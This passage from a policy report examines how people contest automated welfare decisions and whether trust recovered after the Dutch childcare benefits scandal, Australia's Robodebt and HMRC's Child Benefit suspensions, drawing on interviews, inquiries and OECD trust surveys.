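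Advisers can also pool cases. A caseworker sees only her own clients and may treat each wrong payment as a one-off. The Child Poverty Action Group can use its bank of cases to recognise a faulty rule and its template letters to help the people it affects. But few of these advisers can examine how the software works. In *Humans-in-the-Contestability-Loop*, Schmude, Pahr and colleagues (2026) worked with social counselors on an interface to help them understand and challenge a welfare fraud detection system.

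Lawyers turn a person's circumstances into a claim that the agency has to answer. One Boston lawyer said that tenants who face losing their housing often just apologise and promise that it won't happen again. He would tell the authority that the tenant was in treatment for anxiety and depression and would have a new assessment, which gives the authority a reason to expect a change. Near Chennai, the charity's lawyer could ask the high court to force a decision, and sometimes he only had to mention this option. One village leader ignored several requests to supply families with water, but connected it immediately after the lawyer stepped in.

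A lawsuit can also force an agency to hand over files. *Beyond Explanation* (2026) lists 30 disputes over government benefits and records how much evidence the challengers could see. People who challenged an algorithm in Idaho's Medicaid programme, which provides health care for people on low incomes, got full access and won, as did those who challenged the home-care programme in Arkansas. People who challenged automated welfare in Indiana got no access and failed. The files may not have decided these outcomes, because judges are probably more willing to order disclosure when they already think a case is strong. California reversed mass lockouts caused by a fraud check although no outsider had seen the evidence.

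Ombudsmen can usually inspect an agency's files without a lawsuit and at no cost to the citizen. They can also ask whether the same thing has happened to others, as the New South Wales Ombudsman did with the automated orders on people's bank accounts. In most places, though, they can only recommend a remedy.

Journalists can help by making an error embarrassing for the agency responsible. The Detail and the Guardian reported that HMRC was relying on faulty travel records, including bookings people had never used, and The Detail's *HMRC child benefit crackdown under investigation after thousands of families wrongly targeted* describes how the National Audit Office then opened its investigation. A committee of MPs also demanded answers. According to the BBC's *HMRC's suspension of child benefit payments 'cavalier'*, HMRC's chief executive apologised and said it had brought back the employment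 checks. Press coverage was not the only pressure on HMRC, since calls from claimants were also rising that October, but families could learn from the articles that they were not alone.

People with no legal right to a better answer can still put pressure on officials. A woman near Chennai whose husband had disappeared couldn't get a widow's card because she had no death certificate. She and others in the same position applied repeatedly without success, then went together to the district's most senior official to demand the cards. After the media took notice, he issued them immediately.

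This help is scarce, and who gets it depends partly on luck. The coordinators in India went from door to door and recorded which families lacked documents. Helpers in Boston mostly had to wait for people to find them or be referred by another organisation. Legal services there concentrated on keeping tenants in their homes, which left fewer lawyers for people whose applications had failed.

### How people in Finland decide what to trust

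*Trust-Affording Action* (Rannisto and Vainionpää, 2025) examines how, between 2020 and 2023, a small group of Finns judged systems they couldn't inspect. Ten people kept diaries and gave interviews about Koronavilkku, the national Covid-19 contact-tracing app. Later rounds covered an AI banking service and an imagined use of AI in social assistance at Kela, Finland's social insurance institution. Five people with experience of Kela took part in the last round.

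People rarely thought about whether they trusted a system that worked. Rannisto and Vainionpää call this quiet trust, a habit that goes unnoticed until a new technology or an error disturbs it. People then think about the question and settle it with the help of heuristics, or mental shortcuts, after which trust can become a habit again. The researchers describe four shortcuts, which often overlap:

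- With the agent heuristic, people judge the organisation behind the system. An animal care worker reasoned that Kela belongs to the government, so its AI "should be trustworthy in principle".
- With the case heuristic, they judge the situation. During the pandemic, one man saw the app as "a safety net of sorts", and the urgency encouraged people to download it without much scrutiny.
- With the social heuristic, they rely on other people. A law student doubted that the app would work, but registered after he talked about it with a neighbour while they were cleaning rugs.
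- With the interaction heuristic, they take smooth running as a good sign, often without noticing that they are doing so. A retired teacher said that when a system is well built, "you don't even notice it".

The agent heuristic was the most common. That should worry an agency after an error, since people who trusted the software because it was Kela's might come to distrust Kela itself. The interaction heuristic also stops working immediately after an error, because the person has noticed the system. The social heuristic could raise or lower trust. A neighbour who got her money back quickly might reassure a claimant, but one who spent two months on the phone would not.

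These are inferences, because the Kela system was imaginary and the researchers didn't follow anyone through a wrong benefit decision. The nearest thing to a trust violation in the interviews involved the game Pokémon Go. A mother noticed that the camera on her child's phone seemed to focus on their home instead of the creature on the screen, and worried about where the pictures went. She let the child keep playing, but said to point the camera at a white wall or let her do it. The Universal Credit claimant who began checking her statement every month similarly carried on with precautions.

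Finns also trust their institutions more than most people do, so the agent heuristic may help agencies less in other countries. Rannisto works part-time for a consultancy that helped develop Koronavilkku, though he had no role in the project.

### When people want a person

Jo and colleagues asked ten participants to read a mock refusal letter and then question a prototype chatbot about benefit rules. The chatbot gave a much fuller explanation than the letter did, and participants liked being able to ask anything without waiting on hold or feeling judged. The real refusals they had received were often so vague that people reapplied without knowing what to change.

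Several still wanted a person to handle part of the process. One man thought software could collect plain facts such as income and address, but wanted a human for the interview "because there are individual circumstances". When he once had no lease to prove his housing costs, his caseworker suggested another kind of proof. Another participant felt that officials listen to applicants they meet but only check online forms against their criteria, although humans make the decision either way.

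Participants didn't necessarily think humans were fairer. One said that a caseworker had falsely recorded an income of tens of thousands of dollars, and expected AI to be neutral by comparison. This participant still preferred to get information from caseworkers because of their experience. So a claimant may want a human's advice but fear having a human decide the claim.

Half of the participants accepted the chatbot's answers without wanting to check them. That could be harmful after a wrong decision, when a mistake about a deadline can end an appeal. The prototype used GPT-4o, a 2024 model that newer ones have long surpassed, so doubts about its accuracy may be out of date. The wish for somebody who can accept a different document is more about authority than accuracy, so a better model wouldn't satisfy it unless the agency let it make exceptions.

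The researchers recruited their ten participants on Reddit, and nine had a university or professional degree. People who struggle with forms and websites would probably need a person's help more, and they are also the most likely to drop out before they reach one.

### Trust in the helper or in the agency

A woman in Boston who had moved from El Salvador was refused priority status by the housing authority. She appealed with a case manager's support and won, but she still didn't understand why the authority had refused her. She said she would not appeal again, because she was grateful to be in the country and didn't want to bother anybody. The help corrected the decision, but she would probably need as much help to contest another one.

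Advisers depend on their clients' trust. The case manager who worked through clients' friends said she could persuade clients that an appeal was worthwhile only after they had built a relationship and believed her. Clients do not seem to develop similar trust in the agency automatically. Another Boston applicant, whom the authority had twice accused of not replying to its letters, brought in lawyers, city council members and television news. In her experience, officials ignored people from communities of color until somebody more powerful spoke for them. If that is what she learned, a favourable answer would have shown her that the lawyers were effective, but given her little reason to trust the authority when she dealt with it alone.

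The Indian interviews are more encouraging. Interviewees thought officials had become more responsive over time because coordinators and applicants kept pressing them. The coordinators also made an effort to get to know new officials. Help that changes how an office treats everyone may give people a reason to trust the office as well as the helper, but Karusala and colleagues didn't measure changes in trust.

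An agency might gain more by sparing people the work in the first place. Code for America's *How Effective Service Delivery Can Build Trust in Government* reports a survey of people in Minnesota who had renewed their Medicaid cover. Among those whose cover the state renewed automatically, 75% often or always trusted the responsible department to do the right thing for people like them, compared with 66% of those who had to fill in forms. The survey took place several months later, so the difference wasn't just relief. But the state hadn't assigned people at random, and those who filled in forms probably had more complicated finances. The survey also wasn't about errors, so although it fits the idea that burden reduces trust in an agency, it doesn't show how much trust an automatic correction would restore.

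### Losing after a fair hearing

Most people who appeal want a different decision, and a helper can't always get them one. The Boston applicant who had waited for a decade later went through an appeal over the loss of her housing voucher. She accepted that she had no legal defence, but found the appeal intimidating and wished someone had been there to speak for her. With that help, she said, she would have left "with my dignity and my self worth" even without the voucher.

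This is one person's account of help she didn't get. It agrees with the experimental finding that a right to a hearing makes automated decisions seem fairer, and it suggests that an advocate can be valuable even when the case can't be won. But an advocate might have helped her keep her dignity and feel better about herself and the advocate without giving her any more trust in the authority that took away her voucher.

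A hearing may also be less fair than the people running it believe. The hearing officer whom Karusala and colleagues interviewed was confident that she decided on legal grounds and not on how people came across. But one of the lawyers thought hearing officers tended to presume that a tenant had more reason than the authority to misrepresent the facts, so he coached clients to answer briefly and avoid outbursts. If he is right, citizens with a good case but no coaching could lose because of how they came across, without ever knowing it.

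## Did trust recover after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal and Robodebt?

After their worst failures in automated welfare, the Dutch and Australian governments apologised, repaid money and paid compensation, but there is no good evidence that the people they had wronged came to trust them again. National surveys reveal little about these people's trust because they make up only a small part of any national sample. However, there is a detailed record of what each government did afterwards, and research on failing organisations helps to judge which of those actions were likely to restore trust.

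### Repair after an organisation fails

Most research on trust repair concerns a few words after a small mistake, like the apologies tested in experiments. Gillespie and Daly, in *Repairing Trust in Public Sector Agencies*, review what researchers know about larger failures, where an organisation has harmed many people and has to change how it works. They draw on a 2009 model by Gillespie and Graham Dietz, in which the organisation responds at once, diagnoses the failure, reforms itself and then evaluates the reforms. Their own framework for public agencies has five parts, which in practice often overlap:

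- The agency acknowledges the problem quickly, shows concern for the people affected and stops any harm that is still going on.
- It investigates what happened, who caused it and whom it hurt.
- It makes amends by apologising, paying compensation and accepting punishment.
- It reforms its rules, incentives and leadership to prevent a repeat.
- It reports openly on the results and lets outsiders check them.

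Gillespie and Daly strongly warn agencies against denying a failure. If evidence later proves the denial false, people treat it as another violation, which makes the original one harder to repair. In experiments, compensation worked best when the organisation paid voluntarily and gave people more than they had lost. Reforms are more convincing if the organisation adopts them before anyone forces it to.

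Other findings suggest that welfare agencies will find it especially hard to rebuild trust. In one study, apologies restored perceptions of trustworthiness only when people felt fewer negative emotions, and people who depend on a public service tend to feel more of these emotions after a breach of trust. Victims also tend to blame the organisation as a whole, while its staff tend to blame a few individuals within it, so the two groups disagree about what would put things right.

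As Gillespie and Daly acknowledge, little of this evidence comes from public agencies. Much of it concerns trust between two people. The framework is a sensible checklist, but completing it would not guarantee that an agency regained people's trust.

### How Dutch parents came to be treated as fraudsters

The Dutch tax authority paid working parents a childcare benefit in advance, based on estimates of their income and childcare hours, and settled the exact amount later. An algorithm scored applications for risk. According to Bouwmeester (2023), in *System failure in the digital welfare state*, it disproportionately targeted people from ethnic minorities with a second nationality.

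The authority also applied the law in an all-or-nothing way. Parents had to pay part of the childcare costs themselves, and those who couldn't prove they had paid their full share could lose the entire benefit. For example, a mother who had received €10,000 and could not account for €200 of her own payments might owe the full €10,000. The law had no hardship clause that would let officials make an exception. *Sphere transgressions in the Dutch digital welfare state* (2024) recounts that the Netherlands Court of Audit had warned about this in 2006.

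Bouwmeester estimates that the authority wrongly labelled 26,000 recipients as deliberate fraudsters between 2012 and 2018. *Sphere transgressions* gives the same number but dates the accusations to 2005–2019. Many parents had to repay tens of thousands of euros, and the authority could add a fine of up to 100% of the supposed fraud.

Caseworkers did look at these files, but the files misled them. In *Unsafe Social Welfare Systems*, Enbergs, Nouws and Dobbe analysed the tax authority using the safety method that de Troya and colleagues applied to Avola. Several divisions could add or change risk signals in a central database, and each followed its own process. Caseworkers could not tell who had registered, changed or already acted on a signal.

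The authority also kept a monitoring list of people it suspected of fraud or gross negligence. Risk models flagged any new signal about people on the list and passed it to a caseworker, so suspicion led to more checks. Until 2019, the authority also used data from the list to train and test those models, so past suspicions influenced whom the models selected for future checks. People stayed on the list for 4.8 years on average.

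One example is a checkbox called "1x1", which marked people who had unknowingly submitted a faulty return. The box was ticked by default before anyone had assessed the case, and it meant only that someone should look further. Staff at the national debt collection centre were misinformed and thought it marked proven fraud, so they denied those people a personal payment plan. A parent who reached a person at the centre would have spoken to someone who believed a colleague had already established her guilt.

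### Exposure and denial in the Netherlands

Eva González Pérez, a lawyer, took up the cases of parents whose benefits had stopped because they used the same childminding agency. The National Ombudsman criticised the authority's treatment of these parents in 2017. Journalists at the newspaper Trouw and the broadcaster RTL Nieuws kept investigating, as did the MPs Pieter Omtzigt and Renske Leijten.

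The authority also received an internal warning in March 2017, when Sandra Palmen, one of its lawyers, wrote a memo advising that it had acted wrongly and should compensate the parents. Her superiors did not follow the advice, and the memo became public only in 2020. She later became the state secretary responsible for the recovery operation.

The courts gave parents little help at first, as the highest administrative court accepted the all-or-nothing approach until October 2019. Bouwmeester partly attributes the scandal's length to weak control by parliament and the judges, and notes that legal scholars have described similar weaknesses in Norway, where a welfare agency wrongly demanded at least 2,400 repayments and 80 people were wrongly convicted of fraud. Dutch parents who had lost in court therefore had reason to distrust other parts of the state as well as the tax authority.

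Late in 2019 the government agreed to compensate the first group of about 300 families. When parents asked for their files that December, the authority blacked out most of the text. A parliamentary committee reported a year later, and the cabinet resigned on 15 January 2021, nearly four years after Palmen's memo.

### The Dutch recovery operation

In December 2020 the Dutch government promised every wronged parent at least €30,000. It created a separate organisation to assess the claims and gave each parent a personal case handler to guide them through the process and help reconstruct what happened.

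The estimate of 26,000 victims was a poor guide to the workload, because more than 69,000 parents applied by the deadline at the end of 2023. Some were not victims, but staff had to examine each person's history to find out. Staff finished assessing the applications at the end of 2025, five years after the promise of €30,000.

For many families, the process continued after this assessment. Parents who had suffered further damage could claim more through two main government routes: (Gelijk)waardig Herstel, a foundation where parents can tell their story outside the tax authority, and MijnHerstel. According to government answers published by the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, both routes use the same scale of standard amounts, which includes payments for non-material harm. In January 2025 a committee advised the government to change this part of the system. According to a Dutch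 headline from the same month, compensation could drag on for another twenty years.

A personal case handler can spare a parent from explaining her case to a new official at every call. But he works for the state that accused her, and he can't shorten the queue. The advisers in Boston built trust with clients over time, but that trust didn't automatically extend to the housing authority. Parents may similarly like their case handler and still distrust the government. They may find it easier to trust the foundation, which never accused them. Gillespie and Daly use the term transference for trust extending from an intermediary to an institution, and they think the idea needs more research.

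Parents have also struggled to obtain their own files, which they need to understand the accusation and prove the harm they suffered. In the 2025–26 session, MPs debated how parents were disadvantaged because the authority had not supplied their files (*Toeslagenouders die benadeeld worden omdat hun dossiers niet worden verstrekt*). One MP, Ergin, spoke of tens of thousands of ruined lives and of children the authorities had removed from their homes years earlier.

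Another dispute concerns parents who lost benefits because, according to the authority, they hadn't answered its letters. In early 2026, government auditors reported on a sample of these cases. In the files they checked, they found a consistent administrative trail for the mass mailings and no reason to suspect that anyone had tampered with the database. They may well be right, but a mother who remembers no letter can accept their findings only by trusting the authority's records and the government's own auditors over her own memory.

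### A tracker on the recovery website

In 2026 a report by Hackedemia alleged that the website for victims of the childcare benefits scandal sent information about its visitors to Adobe, an American software company. This allegedly included search terms and text that people typed into a chatbot, which could reveal their debts or family problems. *The Tax Authority, the Tracker, and the Trust Wound*, a newsletter post by Pascal, summarises the allegations, but it is AI-generated and not reliable evidence by itself.

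The government confirmed a significant part of this in its answers to MPs' questions about the Adobe tracking. It said it had switched off, on 5 June 2026, the function that sent analytics data to Adobe. Until then, the system had used an identifier and placed tracking cookies on visitors' devices for two years. The government also gave parliament a table of the data it had been sharing when it turned the function off.

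A parent whom the state had wrongly kept on a secret list could easily see hidden tracking on the website meant to help her as the same conduct again. The tracking doesn't show that anybody misused the information or tried to profile the parents. Such tracking is common on commercial websites, and the people who set it up may never have thought about who would visit this one. Pascal also reports that the tax authority said in December 2023 that it had switched off Adobe's cookies as a precaution. If so, that assurance turned out to be wrong.

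### Do the Dutch parents trust the state again?

The Dutch recovery operation has published many figures on applications, assessments and payments, but none of these measures trust. No public survey seems to have followed the same parents from accusation to compensation and asked at each stage how much they trusted the tax authority. Interviews with a few parents could show why some regained trust and others didn't, but not how common each outcome is.

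The parents' behaviour is ambiguous too. More than 69,000 people submitted their cases to the state again, but only the state could pay them, so they would have had to apply even if they did not trust it to treat them fairly this time. The disputes over files and letters at least show that some parents still do not accept the state's account of what happened to them.

The causes of the scandal are only partly gone. A 2020 law added the missing hardship clause, and a separate agency, Dienst Toeslagen, now handles the benefits. Its annual report, *Jaarrapportage 2025* (2026), lists financial recovery for parents as a core task alongside paying benefits correctly and on time. The agency's director looked back on "a good year". But the government does not expect a large reform of the benefits system soon, and meanwhile the agency is trying to reduce repayment demands and simplify the system.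 Parents who receive too much can still face a demand later, though officials can now take hardship into account.

### How Robodebt created debts

Australia's Department of Human Services introduced Robodebt in 2015 to recover overpaid welfare. The software compared the income people had reported to the department with their tax records. Benefits depend on fortnightly income, but tax records usually give an annual total. Where the software lacked fortnightly figures, it divided the annual total evenly across the year.

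In a simplified example, a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for the first half of the year, or A$26,000 in total. She then loses her job, claims benefits for the remaining 13 fortnights and truthfully reports no income. Averaged over 26 fortnights, her earnings appear to be A$1,000 in every fortnight, including those when she earned nothing. If her benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar she earns above A$100 a fortnight, the software would calculate that the department had overpaid her by A$450 a fortnight, a total debt of A$5,850, although she owed nothing.

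Bouwmeester counts about 470,000 recipients who faced wrongful debt collection under Robodebt. The true number is probably somewhat lower, because the Australian government gave the same figure in 2020 for debts, and some people had more than one. Many recipients suffered severe hardship, and Gillespie and Daly cite reports of suicides.

Before the scheme, compliance officers had often asked employers for fortnightly pay details. Robodebt largely removed that step and left recipients to find old payslips, sometimes from several years earlier. Staff could see that averaging produced false debts but couldn't change the method. Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, raised the errors with the head of her department in 2017 and later gave evidence to the public inquiry. Call workers in Allegheny County could overrule a faulty score in an individual case, but officers like Taylor needed the scheme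 itself to change.

### Who exposed Robodebt, and how long the government held out

Early in 2017, recipients began sharing their stories on a website called Not My Debt. Legal aid lawyers helped some of them challenge the debts. That year Terry Carney, a law professor who sat on the tribunal that heard welfare appeals, ruled in several cases that averaging could not prove a debt. The department neither appealed nor stopped the scheme, and because the tribunal did not publish decisions at that level, most recipients couldn't learn that others had won.

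Government lawyers had warned as early as 2014 that averaging might be unlawful. Gillespie and Daly argue that the government refused to listen partly for political reasons. It had campaigned on a crackdown on welfare cheats, so its leaders treated criticism as politically motivated and defended the programme more strongly. A Royal Commission later found that the responsible minister, Alan Tudge, had abused his power by using information about recipients in the media to discourage criticism. People thinking of complaining publicly then had to consider that the government might disclose information about them.

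In November 2019, a Federal Court case brought by a recipient, Deanna Amato, forced the government to defend the method, and it conceded that her debt was unlawful. This was almost three years after the public complaints began and about five years after the internal legal warning.

### Refunds, settlements and a Royal Commission

In May 2020 the government announced that it would refund A$721 million. The following month the prime minister, Scott Morrison, said in parliament that he would apologise for any hurt or harm. That wording left open whether the government had done anything wrong. In November 2020 the government settled a class action on the day the trial was due to start, without admitting liability.

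The Federal Court approved that settlement in 2021. Most of its usual valuation of A$1.8 billion came from cancelling or refunding debts that the government had no right to collect. Only A$112 million was compensation, which would be about A$240 each if divided equally among 470,000 people.

After a change of government, the Royal Commission began work in 2022 and reported in July 2023. Its head, Catherine Holmes, called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". The new government formally apologised in parliament that August, and in November it accepted nearly all of the recommendations, at least in principle.

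The Royal Commission's evidence showed more clearly what officials had known, which reopened the question of compensation. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million. Divided equally among recipients, as before, this is about A$1,000 each, four times the earlier compensation. Without the Royal Commission's findings, recipients would probably have been left with the earlier settlement.

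Holding individuals responsible took longer. In 2024 the Public Service Commission found that 12 current and former officials, including two former heads of department, had breached the code of conduct a total of 97 times. The National Anti-Corruption Commission decided in June 2024 not to investigate the people the Royal Commission had referred to it, but reversed this decision in February 2025 after an independent reconsideration.

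The legal changes on automated decisions have been modest so far. The Royal Commission recommended a consistent legal framework for them, and the government began consulting on one in November 2024. An amendment to the Privacy Act passed in 2024 will require organisations, including federal agencies, to disclose in their privacy policies when they use personal information in automated decisions that could significantly affect people, starting on 10 December 2026. A recipient may well never read the policy, and if she does, she will learn that software may be involved in her case but not whether a particular debt is wrong.

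### What both governments got wrong in the repair

Both governments did most of what Gillespie and Daly recommend, but much of it late and under pressure. Courts, lawyers, journalists and parliamentary investigators forced the main admissions. People who saw the state act only when forced have little evidence that it would correct its next mistake voluntarily. Research also suggests that they would find reforms less reassuring if outsiders imposed them.

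The denials probably did lasting damage of their own. A parent might understand that a tax office had misread her records, but it is harder to excuse officials who kept collecting the money after receiving advice that this was unlawful. An Australian who saw the minister's office use critics' personal information might reasonably conclude that the government had meant to intimidate people like her. In both countries, some people first saw a competence violation, then an integrity violation as more evidence came out.

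The Dutch payments were much more generous than the Australian refunds, which came sooner but at first gave most people little more than their own money back. A flat €30,000 would exceed some parents' financial losses, which should help according to the compensation experiments. But those experiments involved losses of money or other resources, and none made people wait five years. They provide little evidence about families that lost their homes or their children.

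The Australian government that apologised for Robodebt in 2023 also had the advantage that its ministers had not run the scheme. In several studies, trust recovered faster when the leaders responsible for a failure were replaced. In the Netherlands, Mark Rutte resigned with his cabinet over the childcare benefits scandal and then led the next cabinet, so parents could fairly doubt whether his resignation was a punishment. However, politicians risk very little by apologising for what their opponents did, and recipients in Australia may have noticed this.

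Neither government can easily show that its reforms have worked. Australia stopped income averaging, but in 2023 the Commonwealth Ombudsman found that the department had for many years also calculated debts using another unlawful method of allocating earnings to fortnights. An honest agency should announce such a discovery, but doing so may lower trust. Gillespie and Daly call this a paradox of transparency, because openness can reduce trust in the short term by revealing problems, while concealment can do more damage in the long term.

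### A British mistake reversed within months

HMRC's travel-data enquiries are a useful contrast. After press reports of wrongly suspended payments, HMRC apologised, brought back a payroll check, and began giving families time to reply before it stopped a payment.

The table compares the main dates in the three cases.

| Step | Dutch childcare benefits | Robodebt | UK Child Benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
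| Public warning | 2017 | Early 2017 | Autumn 2025 |
| Government or agency concedes | Late 2019 for the first group, 2020 for others | November 2019 | Autumn 2025 |
| Correction | Assessments completed by end of 2025 | Refunds from 2020, further compensation agreed in 2025 | 93% of eligible families' cases closed by end of 2025 |

The British error was easier to undo. HMRC had to restore a payment that had stopped recently, and it could confirm many families' eligibility from payroll records it already held. It had not spent years collecting false debts or defending its method in court. Its speed therefore doesn't prove that the Dutch and Australian governments could have repaired everything in a few months, but they could have stopped adding new victims much earlier.

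Evidence on trust is weak here too, since the National Audit Office relied on press coverage and scrutiny in Parliament, and the low number of complaints is ambiguous. Correcting an error promptly should leave less trust to rebuild, but no one has surveyed the families about this.

### What the OECD survey measured

The best comparable figures on trust come from a survey by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy democracies. In most countries it ran between September and November 2025. Respondents rated their trust in each institution from 0 to 10. The table, from the OECD's *Drivers of trust over time* (2026), gives the share who answered 6 or more, which the OECD counts as high or moderately high trust. The average covers the countries that took part in both years.

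| Country | Civil service, 2023 | Civil service, 2025 | National government, 2023 | National government, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | 52% | 47% | 44% | 39% |
| Australia | 50% | 60% | 46% | 51% |
| United Kingdom | 45% | 39% | 29% | 33% |
| OECD average | 46% | 46% | 40% | 41% |

Trust in Australia's national government rose from 38% in 2021 to 51% in 2025, but this doesn't establish that Australia repaired the damage and the Netherlands didn't. An Australian government press release, *New OECD survey shows highest ever levels of trust*, presented the rise as record trust in "public institutions", although the figures don't measure trust in the civil service. A minister credited the rise to shorter waiting times and greater integrity in the public service.

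The 2025 General Social Survey, however, found widespread declines in Australians' trust in other people and in the country's institutions, according to *How do Australians really feel about each other*, a report by the public broadcaster SBS. The two surveys use different questions, but their conflicting results are a reason not to conclude much from the OECD's ten-point rise.

Disappointment with politics may also explain some of the Dutch decline in the OECD survey, since the governing coalition collapsed in June 2025. Statistics Netherlands' *Trust in politicians and parliament in 2025 at lowest level since 2012* reports that 21% of people trusted politicians that year, while trust in civil servants was 47%, about the same as a year earlier. In the OECD survey, 70% of Dutch respondents still trusted the courts, although judges had accepted the harsh treatment of parents for years.

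In Britain, the survey took place during roughly the same months as the news about Child Benefit, and trust in the civil service had fallen by six points since 2023. This doesn't show that HMRC's error caused the fall, because other things also happened in the two years between the surveys, and the survey did not ask about HMRC.

### Why averages hide the people harmed

A small group's experience can barely change a national average. The people a scandal harms directly change the average by roughly their share of the population multiplied by the change in their trust. The Netherlands has about 15 million adults, so even if all 69,000 applicants had been victims, they would make up less than 0.5% of adults. If their trust in the civil service had fallen from the 2023 average of 52% to zero, the national figure would have dropped by about a quarter of a percentage point. It would have risen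 by only that much if they had all regained their trust, whereas the actual change was five points.

Australia had more victims, but changes in their trust could explain only a small part of the national rise. If 470,000 of about 21 million adults had no trust in the civil service in 2023 and 60% of them had trust in 2025, the national figure would have risen by about 1.3 points. It actually rose by ten. A survey of 2,000 people in each country would include about 45 Robodebt victims and perhaps nine Dutch applicants. Nine people are too few for a reliable estimate, even if the survey had identified them.

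The survey may also reach these people less often than others. In most countries it was online, and the OECD's survey company filled quotas to make the sample resemble the population instead of drawing names at random. Quotas for characteristics such as age or education don't ensure that the sample includes people who have stopped dealing with the state. The first round took place in 2021, after both scandals had become public, so the survey has no earlier measure of trust against which to judge recovery.

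Scandals also affect people who only read about them, and national figures might reflect that wider effect. But the OECD found that trust in the civil service depends on people's daily dealings with the state and also on how well they think the government uses evidence and prepares for emergencies. In a question close to the Dutch parents' experience, the OECD survey asked how likely a civil servant would be to allow people a "right to error", meaning some tolerance for honest mistakes. People who thought this especially likely were only 1.0 percentage point more likely to trust the civil service. Perhaps most people have never needed such tolerance and give it little thought.

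The OECD's *Day-to-day interactions with public institutions and their implications for trust* (2026) similarly suggests that general satisfaction with services may hide how much a failure matters when it happens. Across the OECD, 68% of people who had recently used administrative services were satisfied with them, but only 53% of people thought the state would treat their application for a benefit or service fairly.

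Comparing victims with the national average would not isolate the scandals' effect on trust either, because many victims belonged to groups that trust the government less anyway. The OECD's *Socioeconomic conditions, political agency and trust* (2026) describes systematic gaps in trust between groups, and an OECD country note on Belgium (2026) gives their average size. People who feel that they have a say in politics are 47 percentage points more likely to trust the national government than those who don't, and people without financial worries are 18 points more likely to trust it than those with them. Low trust among Robodebt's victims could therefore partly reflect the poverty that led them to claim benefits, but the debts may also have worsened their finances and left them feeling that nobody listened.

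Recovery may also take longer than governments expect. In Greece, the share of people who tended to trust the national government averaged 44% before 2008, fell to 7% in 2012 during the economic crisis, and had not risen above 37% by 2023, even though the economy had improved. A national depression is very different from a false debt notice, but the OECD's explanation, that trust may lag behind real improvements, could apply to both. If it does, Dutch parents whose compensation was settled only in 2025 may not yet have had enough ordinary dealings with the benefits agency to decide whether it has changed.
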